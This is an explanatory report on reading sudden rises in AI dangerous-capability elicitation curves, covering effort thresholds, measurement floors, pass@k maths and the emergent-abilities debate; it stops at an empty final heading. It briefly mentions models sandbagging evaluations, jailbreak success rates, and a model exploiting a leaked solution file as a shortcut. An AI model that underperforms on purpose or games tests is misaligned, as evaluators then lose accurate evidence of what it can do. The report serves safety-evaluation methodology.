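# Sudden rises in capability elicitation curves: dangerous capability or measurement floor

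## What an elicitation curve shows, and four ways to read a sudden rise

An elicitation curve is a graph of an AI model's score on a test against the effort that evaluators put into getting the model to perform. Evaluators draw these curves mainly for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. In many of them, the score stays at or near zero over a wide range of effort and then climbs steeply. The climb may mean that a dangerous ability becomes available only after a certain amount of effort. It may also mean that the test was too coarse to register an ability that had already been growing. Which explanation is right affects how much a low score on a low-effort test should reassure anyone.

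### Dangerous-capability evaluations and elicitation

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how well a model can do things that would help cause severe harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe Google DeepMind's method. The developer assembles a suite of tasks that represent what a malicious user would need done, then tries to get its own model to score highly on them. A low score supports the argument that the model lacks the ability and that the developer needs no special safeguards. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list the usual subjects: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. They also judge that current tests cannot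 rule out any given harmful capability.

Low scores are hard to interpret because a model that fails when asked once in plain words may succeed with better instructions, a command line and more time. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, including latent abilities, which it already has but does not show under ordinary prompting. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists common techniques: prompts that encourage the model to plan, access to tools, picking the best of many answers, and software that leads the model through repeated rounds of work. According to AISI, such techniques can improve performance by as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would.

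Evaluators go to this trouble because attackers might do the same. Shah and colleagues point out that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's own testers did. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to minimise under-elicitation and to match their elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers.

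*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) discusses a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). Evaluators observe only performance, and the definition doesn't specify how much effort counts as trying. A model that can use a thousand tokens and one that can use a hundred million are both trying, in some sense. An elicitation curve avoids having to settle this by plotting the result for each amount of effort.

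### The shape of the curve

The horizontal axis can measure several kinds of effort. Evaluators can vary the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or the number of attempts, neither of which changes the model. They can also vary the number of training examples or the number of parameters that further training can alter, both of which change the model. Hours of expert work may or may not change it, depending on what the experts do. An "increase in effort" therefore means little unless evaluators name the unit.

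The typical curve is flat and close to zero on the left, rises steeply in the middle, and levels off on the right, often short of a perfect score. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the effort by the same factor. Here, a rise is "sudden" if most of it falls within roughly a tenfold increase in effort, regardless of how much time that takes.

This example uses invented data to illustrate the shape of the curve. An evaluator gives one model one multi-step task. Each run is an independent attempt under a stated budget, and it counts as a success only if the model completes the last step. The evaluator makes 20 runs at each of six budgets, 120 in all.

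| Token budget per run | Successes in 20 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3M | 0 | 0% |
| 1M | 0 | 0% |
| 3M | 1 | 5% |
| 10M | 8 | 40% |
| 30M | 15 | 75% |
| 100M | 16 | 80% |

The table does not establish that the model has no ability at this task with 1M tokens or fewer, that the ability first appears somewhere between 3M and 10M, or that a company could make the model safe by limiting users to 1M tokens per run. Nor does it establish that 80% is the best the model will ever do. A hasty reader might draw all of these conclusions, and they could all be true.

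Three terms describe the rise. The onset is the lowest effort at which an evaluator observes a success, here 3M tokens. It depends on the number of runs. At 1M tokens, 200 runs might have produced a success that 20 runs missed, which would lower the onset even though the model was the same. The midpoint, or E50, is the effort at which a fitted curve is halfway between its floor and its top. With a floor near zero and a top near 80%, it is about 10M tokens. The slope, *h*, is the fitted parameter for how steeply the score rises with the logarithm of effort.

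A curve describes one model on one task set under one protocol, and changing the protocol can change the curve even when the total effort stays the same. Suppose the true success rate at 3M tokens is 5%. An attacker who splits 30M tokens into ten separate runs of 3M will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In the table, a single 30M-token run succeeded 75% of the time.

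### Effort thresholds and policy thresholds

The word "threshold" has two unrelated meanings in discussions of these curves. An effort threshold is a level of effort around which the score rises steeply, which an evaluator estimates from data. A policy threshold is a chosen level of capability at which a developer or a law requires safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets policy thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI believes Astra, "with the right tools and access", can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work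 out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Because this finding depends on tools and access, it sits some way along the effort axis, not at its start. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

To apply a policy threshold, a developer has to translate it into a test score, and whether a model reaches that score can depend on effort. If the developer decides that 50% success on the constructed task calls for safeguards, the model falls short at 10M tokens and passes at 30M. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* makes the same point with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2M tokens and 30% at 50M, an increase that could take it past a policy threshold. Moving the 50% line would not change the midpoint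 of the curve. A harmless task, such as sorting holiday photographs, could have exactly the same effort threshold and need no policy threshold.

### Four readings of the rise

The simplest reading is an effort requirement, meaning that the model can do the task, but only with about that much effort. Each step of a long task uses tokens, so a run that stops at 1M tokens may end before the task is finished. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes what looks like a real case, a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with a budget under 30M tokens. On this reading, the zeros in the constructed table are accurate, because a user with 1M tokens for a run would also fail. How reassuring that is depends on the price of a longer run. AISI's cyber runs with a 50M-token limit cost around $10 each on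 average, so an effort threshold at 10M tokens would stop almost nobody who meant harm.

The same table could also reflect a measurement floor, the level below which a test cannot register differences in ability. A pass-or-fail score on the last step of a long task has a high floor. Suppose that the model completes two of ten steps with 0.3M tokens and seven with 1M. The score is zero both times. Small samples add to the problem, since a model that succeeds in one run out of fifty will fail all of twenty runs about two times in three. If this is what happened, the model was making progress throughout the flat part of the curve, and much of the steepness of the rise is due to the scoring. A milestone score, which gives partial credit for intermediate steps, could reveal this progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) scores The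 Last Ones this way, by the share of its 32 steps that a run completes.

Researchers have had much the same argument about training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes one camp that attributes sudden breakthroughs in larger models to abilities unlocked at a certain size, and another that attributes them to metrics with a cut-off. The paper proposes that otherwise identical training runs end up in two clusters, good and bad, and that the odds of each shift gradually with size. A jump can therefore come from gradual change without the metric being at fault, which is a reason not to assume that the two camps' explanations are the only ones for elicitation curves either.

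Supplied ability is the possibility that the added effort taught the model the skill or did part of the task for it. This concern is most obvious with further training on examples, where it can be hard to tell whether the training brought out an ability or instilled it. It also arises when evaluators add help along with budget. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) separately estimates the effects of extra computation and extra information for six models. At 24 points where all six did badly, extra information raised success by 0.12 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the effect was statistically significant for every model. Extra computation raised success by only 0.03 for GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.5, the two strongest models, an effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An evaluator who raised the token budget, added hints and then plotted the score against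 tokens would attribute the effect of the hints to the tokens.

A result can matter for safety even if the skill came from outside the model. If the attackers the evaluator has in mind could supply the same hints or training data, the relevant threat is the model combined with that help. If the help came from a specialist whom no plausible attacker could recruit, the curve overstates the danger. This is one reason the European code ties elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers.

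Finally, the successes may be false. The answer may have leaked into the model's training data or onto the test machine, the task may have an unintended shortcut, or the scorer may accept wrong work. Such faults can cause a steep rise as well as an even lift across the whole curve. Suppose someone left a solution file deep in a directory of the test machine, and the model rarely explores that far with 1M tokens but usually does with 30M. The record would then look just like the constructed table, even if the model could not do the intended task at any budget.

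More than one reading can apply, and the effort requirement and the measurement floor are especially compatible. A model may make steady progress between 0.3M and 1M tokens that the scorer misses, and still need 10M to finish the task. It would then be true both that its ability was already growing at 1M, as measured by progress, and that it could not yet complete the task. A few of the 15 successes at 30M tokens could also be shortcuts, which would lower the top of the curve without eliminating the rise.

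### What the successes settle, and what a flat curve leaves open

If even one of the 16 successes at 100M tokens is valid, the model can complete the task with that budget and the tools it had, however often it failed at smaller budgets. One success does not show the reliability that the philosophical definition requires, but an attacker who can retry cheaply may not need it. Failures are much weaker evidence because, as Casper and colleagues note, the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

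Once someone has checked that the successes are genuine and that the evaluator did not supply the skill, the dispute is mostly about the flat part of the curve, and it matters in practice. McFadyen and colleagues observe that the high end of the curve is informative about what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the low end about misuse by people with few resources. If the flat part reflects an effort requirement, people with few resources do fail for now. If it reflects a measurement floor, they may be closer to succeeding than the zeros suggest, and a finer test could have given warning before the rise.

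Unlike a sudden rise, a curve that stays flat over its whole range gives the evaluator no successes to reason from. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have applied too little effort or the wrong kind. A budget cut-off, a limit that ends a run before its outcome is known, can keep the score at zero by itself. The model may also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the evaluation, which Apollo Research (2026) discusses as a threat to safety testing.

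*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report of a joint testing exercise, describes such a case. The testers simulated a range of token limits, and for one model a substantially larger budget brought a negligible gain on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. That is fair evidence that the token budget was not limiting the model within the range tested, but it doesn't show what better tools or further training would have done. The choice of range can also easily mislead. In the constructed data set, an evaluator who tested only the two smallest budgets would have seen 40 failures in 40 runs, from a model that succeeds three times in four with 30M tokens.

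## How gradual improvement can produce a sudden rise

A success rate can climb steeply even when everything that contributes to it changes gradually or not at all. Arithmetic alone can produce this rise when a task has many steps, a model gets many attempts, the work has a minimum length, or a scorer turns a continuous quantity into pass or fail. These mechanisms can produce almost identical curves, but they differ in how close the model is to success on the flat part of the curve, which is what an evaluator most wants to know.

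### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose a task has *L* steps, a run succeeds only if every step succeeds, and each step succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others. The run then succeeds with probability *q^L*. The table applies this formula to 32 steps, the number in The Last Ones, and assumes that a run ends at its first failed step.

| Reliability per step | Runs that complete all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
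|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 |

Raising the per-step success rate from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the errors and more than doubles how far an average run gets, but it adds only three percentage points to the completion rate. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.98 adds 33 points. An evaluator who records only completed runs will therefore miss most of the early improvement and then see a sudden rise.

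Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain sudden gains in larger models. They assumed that a model's error on each token shrinks smoothly, as a power law, as the model grows. If an answer counts only when all *L* of its tokens are right, accuracy is roughly exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α)^*L*, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The same formula works with effort in place of *N* if effort reduces errors in the same way. If α is −1, doubling *L* then doubles the effort needed to reach any given accuracy. On a logarithmic effort axis, this shifts the curve without changing its shape, so a longer task has a longer flat part but no steeper a climb.

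The formula assumes that the steps are independent. According to the paper, this is not true even of tokens, although the approximation matched the pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic fairly well. Independence is a bigger assumption for an agent breaking into a network, because errors may cluster in certain runs. If half of all runs have a per-step reliability of 0.99 and the other half 0.80, the average is about 0.90, but 36% of runs finish, compared with the 3% the formula gives for the average.

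An agent may also notice a failed step and try it again. Allowing one retry raises a step's reliability from 0.90 to 0.99, because the step then fails only if both tries fail. This raises the completion rate for 32 steps from 3% to 72%, and a successful run takes about 35 tries on average instead of 32. A budget with a little room for corrections can therefore greatly increase the completion rate, as long as the agent can tell that something went wrong and keeps the progress it has made.

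### Independent retries and pass@k

Retrying a whole task from the beginning has a much weaker effect. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.001, this is 0.1% for one attempt, 1% for ten, 9.5% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.9% for 10,000.

On a logarithmic axis, that looks like an effort threshold at several hundred attempts. About 70% of the rise falls between 256 and 2,558 attempts, so it meets the definition of "sudden" used here, even though *p* never changes. On a linear axis, the flat part disappears because the first attempt adds a tenth of a percentage point and each later one adds slightly less. The rise still matters in practice, since someone with 1,000 attempts is much more dangerous than someone with ten.

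Researchers call this quantity pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimated it by making *n* attempts, counting the *c* successes, and working out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts would contain at least one success:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. In the constructed data set, one of the 20 runs at 3M tokens succeeded. Half of all groups of ten runs contain that success, so the estimate of pass@10 is 50%. Putting the observed 5% into the retry formula gives 40%. The group estimate is right on average, while the retry formula's estimate is too low on average, but both are unreliable when based on a single success.

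### Could retries explain the constructed data?

The retry formula can show when retries alone cannot explain a steep curve. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is at most *kp*, the sum of their separate chances, so retries alone cannot raise the success rate by a larger factor than the number of tokens. If using ten times the tokens raises the success rate twentyfold, the longer runs must be doing something that a series of short runs would not.

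In the constructed data, the token budget rises from 3M to 10M, a factor of about 3.3. If the extra tokens only allowed more independent retries, a 5% success rate at 3M would rise to 1 − 0.95^(10/3), or about 16%, at 10M. The evaluator observed 40%, which seems to rule out retries as the full explanation.

One success in 20 runs at 3M is too little evidence to rule out retries as the explanation for the 40% success rate at 10M. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the rate at 3M is 0.1% to 25%, which predicts between 0.4% and 61% at 10M. Retries would produce 40% at 10M if the true rate at 3M were 14%, and a model with that rate would succeed at most once in 20 runs about one time in five. More runs would settle the question. With 200 runs at each budget and the same observed rates, the interval at 3M would end at 9%, which predicts 27% at 10M, below the 33% at which the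 interval around the observed 40% would begin.

The limit also holds for tests that mix easy and hard tasks. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that the average failure rate after *k* attempts is at least the failure rate after *n* attempts raised to the power *k*/*n*, for any *k* above *n*. In the example, the failure rate must be at least 0.95^(10/3), or 84%, so retries could raise the success rate to at most 16% on any mixture of tasks. Staying under the limit doesn't establish that retries explain a curve, since many other processes also rise slowly.

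The limit assumes that every attempt starts afresh with the same chance of success, so a curve that breaks the limit rules that assumption out. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the assumption excludes an agent that reflects on its mistakes, repairs code after running it, or adapts an attack to the responses it gets. A competent agent given a long run would therefore be expected to break the limit, and the resulting curve fits an effort requirement and a measurement floor equally well.

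### A minimum amount of serial work

Some tasks have steps that must happen in order. An intruder cannot search a machine before getting into it or use a password before finding it. If such a sequence took at least 5M tokens, the success rate would be zero at every per-run budget below that. A thousand separate runs of 1M tokens would all fail, even though together they would use 200 times the minimum for one successful run. Of all the mechanisms, this one is closest to what people usually mean by an effort threshold.

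Real runs vary, since one may find the password quickly and another may take a wrong turn. The curve then shows the share of runs that have succeeded within each token budget. Suppose that 80% of runs would eventually succeed, that half of those do so within 10M tokens, and that the number of tokens they need follows a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two. The success rate is then 3% at 3M, 40% at 10M, 75% at 30M and 80% at 100M, very close to the constructed table. The curve is steeper when runs need similar numbers of tokens. If a model's runs vary widely, its curve rises more gently, even though tokens matter just as much to its success.

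Attempts at The Last Ones failed at every budget under 30M tokens, which is consistent with a minimum of this kind but does not establish one. There is a loose parallel in training. In experiments with small networks, Zhao and colleagues found that single-layer networks never learned to add numbers longer than those in their training data, however wide the layer was. Networks that could do this appeared abruptly once there were three layers. Layers work in sequence, so extra width could not replace missing depth, much as extra short runs cannot replace a long one. The parallel is limited because adding layers changes what a network can learn, whereas adding tokens gives the same network more time.

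### Pass-or-fail scoring of a continuous quantity

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of the scoring effect. Let *Z* be a continuous score and τ the pass mark. A binary test measures only the probability that *Z* is greater than τ. If *Z* rises steadily with the logarithm of scale and has no random variation, the measured result jumps from 0 to 1 when *Z* passes τ.

If results vary between runs, the jump becomes a slope. Suppose the quality of a model's work averages 50 points at 1M tokens and rises 10 points with every tenfold increase in tokens, and the pass mark is 60. If runs vary around the average with a standard deviation of 3 points, the pass rate is 0.04% at 1M tokens, 4% at 3M, 50% at 10M and 94% at 30M. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the pass rates are 16%, 30%, 50% and 68%. A more consistent model therefore has a steeper curve, even if its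 average quality improves no faster.

Apart from the 80% ceiling, the steeper series is practically the same curve as in the serial-work example, but the two models are in very different positions at 1M tokens. In the serial case, nearly every run has been stopped well before finishing. In the scoring case, the typical run has produced work worth 50 of the 60 points it needs to pass, and a better test could have recorded that. Fitting a pass-or-fail curve more carefully cannot recover this difference, because pass-or-fail scores leave out the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

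A pass mark can reflect a real threshold. An exploit either gives an attacker access to a machine or fails, and the attacker gains little from one that almost works. In such cases, pass-or-fail scoring measures present danger correctly, even if it gives little warning of a rise.

The next table compares the constructed data with the number of successes each explanation predicts in 20 runs. The retry column assumes a constant 3.7% chance of success per million tokens, the best fit to the four smallest budgets. The next column uses the serial-work example, and a pass mark with a suitable ceiling would give nearly the same numbers. The last column assumes a 32-step task in which the error rate per step is inversely proportional to effort raised to the power 1.3. Each step succeeds about 98% of the time at 10M tokens, and the overall success rate has a ceiling of 80%.

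| Token budget per run | Observed successes | Retries alone | Serial work or pass mark | Compounding steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3M | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1M | 0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3M | 1 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 10M | 8 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 30M | 15 | 13.4 | 15.1 | 13.6 |
| 100M | 16 | 19.5 | 16.0 | 15.5 |

The retry explanation involves no threshold, yet it fits surprisingly well up to 30M tokens. It fails at 100M, where it predicts almost complete success. At that predicted rate, a model would fail four or more times in 20 runs in only about one in a thousand such experiments. The explanations in the other columns fit throughout, but they had more adjustable numbers, and the 80% ceiling is an assumption taken from the data. The retry explanation is consistent with the eye-catching rise from 5% to 40%, but not with the levelling-off at the top.

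### Averaging tasks of different difficulty

The constructed data set has one task, but most published curves average over many tasks. Averaging can hide steep rises, just as scoring can create them.

Suppose a model solves five tasks with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 per attempt. Each task has the steep retry curve described above. The average success rate over all five is 2% at one attempt, 15% at ten, 35% at 100, 55% at 1,000 and 75% at 10,000. That is almost a straight line on a logarithmic axis, because each task's curve starts to climb as the previous one levels off. The average doesn't show that the model goes from almost always failing each task to almost always solving it within a limited range of attempts.

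Brown and colleagues observed this kind of gradual climb in real models. They had models attempt each of a set of mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. Coverage often rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over four orders of magnitude. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. If each attempt had had the same 0.02% chance of success on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. Actual coverage was much lower because the problems varied widely in difficulty, and the model had almost no chance of solving most of them.

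*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the spread of difficulty across problems affects the failure rate. For a single problem with success rate *p* per attempt, the chance of failing all *k* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. Over many problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate often shrinks only as a power law, *ak*^(−*b*). This quantity is close to the average failure rate once success is high. For example, if the per-attempt success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), or about 9% after ten attempts. A single problem with *p* = 0.5, the same average chance per attempt, would have a failure rate of about 0.1% after ten attempts.

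The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* arises exactly when the density of problems with very small *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), so there must be enough nearly impossible problems. The mathematics data from the earlier work fitted this account. So did attempts to jailbreak several leading models, which means getting them to comply with harmful requests they were trained to refuse. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose success rate under attack rose faster than any power law. Attacks had succeeded on every one of its prompts within the budget, so it had no tail of very hard prompts to slow the rise in the average.

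A smooth rise in the benchmark average is therefore no evidence against a steep rise on the one task that matters. If the average itself rises steeply, that suggests the tasks are similar in difficulty or that something affected them all at once, such as a tool that starts working above a certain budget.

The same spread of difficulty makes it hard to predict the results of many attempts from a few. Kazdan and colleagues criticise the usual practice of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of success rate and number of attempts, because the points all come from the same samples and so are not independent, and because the trend for few attempts may not hold for many. They recommend fitting a flexible distribution of difficulties instead, and their predictions came closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem.

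Singh and Singh show that this still depends on the distribution the analyst assumes. In four sets of results with 16 attempts per problem, the failure rate at 1,000 attempts remained uncertain by factors ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600, even after they removed ordinary sampling error. Adding problems does not help, because only more attempts at each problem can distinguish one the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving from one it can never solve. An evaluator worried about attackers who can retry thousands of times would therefore need to run many attempts on at least the hardest tasks.

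A model's score may stay at zero even after very many attempts. Pythia, an older family of models, solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues attribute to a lack of programming material in its training. On MATH, a set of word problems, they found that going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, from 82.9% to 98.4%. When automatic methods had to pick out the correct answer, the largest gain was from 40.5% to 41.4%. How much retries help an attacker therefore depends on how well the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker can tell at once whether a password worked, but someone with a thousand candidate recipes for a toxin can't immediately tell which ones would work.

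Retry curves also vary between models. Brown and colleagues found that models from one family have S-shaped curves with similar slopes, shifted left or right, so a stronger model needs fewer attempts to reach the same coverage. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) models coding success as a function of both attempts and training compute. It finds that extra attempts help more as training compute increases, when the benefit is measured on the paper's logarithmic scale. If that holds for dangerous tasks, an elicitation curve from last year's model will understate how much retries help the next one.

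### The dispute over emergent abilities

The parallel debate about training began in 2022, when Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that are absent in small models and appear abruptly in large ones. In that debate, the horizontal axis is model size or the computing power used for training, so each point is a different model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

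Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed these sudden rises to the choice of metric and, to a lesser extent, to small test sets. They asked GPT-3 models of several sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. On longer answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when only fully correct answers counted, but the same answers improved smoothly with model size when scored by the number of wrong tokens. When the researchers generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the all-or-nothing metric. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

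This part of the debate applies directly to elicitation curves, because the argument depends on the scoring, not on what the horizontal axis measures. The finding about test size also applies.

Critics have replied that performance on some tasks still jumps under continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, cites modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script as examples. It also objects to the statistic used to count emergent abilities in BIG-Bench. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below its cut-off for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump.

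In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) offered stronger evidence that some jumps are real. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same kind of data and plotted test performance against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of the 12 tests, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

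They repeated the analysis for the exam questions with two continuous metrics, and the turning point remained. One of them, the Brier score, measures the squared error of a model's stated probabilities. It improved before the turning point because the models were learning to guess evenly. A model that gives each of four answers a probability of 25% scores 0.75, and no model did better than that until its loss had fallen far enough. A finer score can therefore register improvement unrelated to the ability being tested. Milestone scores can have the same problem if the early milestones are easy for reasons unrelated to the final one.

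Two later papers give some support, though both studied models far smaller than those that evaluators test for dangerous capabilities. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models of different sizes mostly acquired particular recall skills at the same loss, although the smallest model was an exception on one skill. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that appear at the same time in several continuous measures, so they are hard to attribute to any one metric.

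All of this concerns how a model acquires an ability during training. When the horizontal axis is tokens or attempts, the model has already been trained and its pre-training loss is fixed, so the turning point that Du and colleagues found cannot occur along the curve. It could explain why one model's curve is flat and another's rises. It may also be relevant when the elicitation effort consists of further training.

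Some of the disagreement comes from having too few data points. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, note that earlier studies often had about five models spread over many orders of magnitude, so a steep but smooth S-curve could look like a break. With dozens of models from different families, they found smooth curves on four tasks previously described as emergent. They could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to forecast where the rise would occur. They also published predictions in advance that held up for later models, including one more than 50 times larger than the 7-billion-parameter model at their usual cut-off. They used ordinary accuracy scores, so a steep rise may be smooth and predictable without any change of metric if the measurements are close enough together. The constructed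 data set has no token budgets between 3M and 10M, where the success rate rises from 5% to 40%.

Random variation between training runs can also make a gradual change look sudden. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size on an addition task, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. The results fell into two clusters, good and bad. As networks grew, the odds of success rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network at each size would probably have seen a jump. The two clusters remained distinct under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring had not created them.

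They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its final layers and retraining it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing, and others scored close to zero. The copies that scored close to zero had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format. A score well below guessing is a sign that something other than a lack of subject knowledge is lowering it.

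Evaluators who draw elicitation curves repeat runs, whereas these researchers repeated trainings, but an average can hide the same kind of split. At 10M tokens in the constructed data, 12 of the 20 runs failed. The success rate would be 40% whether all 12 went wrong at the first step or all 12 got to within one step of the end.

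## Fitting the curve: what data can say about a threshold

Several mechanisms reproduce the constructed data, so it helps to describe the rise without choosing among them. Pharmacologists already use a suitable curve, because the share of animals that respond to a drug often follows the same S-shape when plotted against the dose. Fitting that curve estimates where the effort threshold lies and how steep the rise is, each with a margin of error. It also shows how little we can conclude about the flat part from 40 failures.

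### The four-parameter curve

The curve is

P(E) = floor + (top − floor) / (1 + (E50/E)^*h*)

where P(E) is the success rate at effort E. The floor is the rate with negligible effort. That would be zero for a long hacking task, which nobody completes by luck, and 25% for a question with four options. The top is the rate the curve approaches as effort grows. At E = E50 the denominator equals 2, which puts the curve exactly halfway between floor and top. The slope *h* controls how quickly it moves from one to the other. Getting from 10% to 90% of the way up takes an 81-fold increase in effort if *h* is 1, but only a 5.8-fold increase if *h* is 2.5.

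Rearranging the formula explains the logarithmic axis:

(P − floor) / (top − P) = (E/E50)^*h*

The left side is the ratio of how far the curve has climbed to how far it still has to go. If *h* is 2.5, doubling the effort multiplies this ratio by 5.7, whether from 1M tokens to 2M or from 50M to 100M. Only ratios of effort matter, and equal ratios take up equal distances on a logarithmic axis. A linear axis would also squeeze four of the six constructed budgets into its leftmost tenth. The same formula works for curves over training examples or trained parameters, though E50 then has a different unit and meaning.

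To fit the curve, an analyst looks for the parameters under which the observed results would have been most probable. If the evaluator made *n* runs at some budget and *s* succeeded, that budget contributes

*s* ln P(E) + (*n* − *s*) ln(1 − P(E))

to the log-likelihood, and the analyst adds up the contributions and searches for the highest total. This binomial likelihood treats results near zero differently from results in the middle. Eight successes where the curve predicts seven is unremarkable. One success in 20 where the curve predicts a rate of 0.01% would happen about once in 500 experiments, so the likelihood heavily penalises any curve that low. An ordinary least-squares fit to the percentages would miss this.

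### Guess rates and lapse rates

Psychologists who study perception fit almost the same curve to the share of faint signals a person detects. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, write it as γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x), where F is any S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. The guess rate, γ, is the success rate with no signal. The lapse rate, λ, is the share of trials a person gets wrong however strong the signal, perhaps because of a blink. In this report's terms, the floor is γ and the top is 1 − λ.

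Test theory has a version with three parameters. It gives the probability that someone of ability θ answers a question correctly as

*c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

with *c* for guessing, β for the question's difficulty and α for how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adapts this to language models by putting the logarithm of a model's size in place of θ. If the logarithm of effort goes there instead, the result is the pharmacologists' curve, with α as *h*, β as the logarithm of E50, and the top fixed at 100%.

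Fixing the top of the curve at 100% can badly distort the fit. Wichmann and Hill give an example in which an observer completes six blocks of trials and gets the first 49 answers right in the easiest block. If the observer blinks and gets the 50th wrong, the fitted slope falls from 1.045 to 0.560. A curve that must reach 100% gives an error at high signal strength almost no probability, and only flattening the whole curve can raise that probability. When they let the lapse rate vary, the slope barely changed, to 1.062.

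Wichmann and Hill then simulated 672,000 data sets, each with six signal strengths. Fixing the lapse rate at zero made slope estimates up to 30% too low. More trials narrowed the error bars without reducing this bias, so the true value often lay outside the 95% interval. They also concluded that 120 trials were too few for reliable estimates under some placements of the six points, even with a free lapse rate. The constructed data set is the same size, with six budgets and 120 runs.

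### The fit to the constructed data

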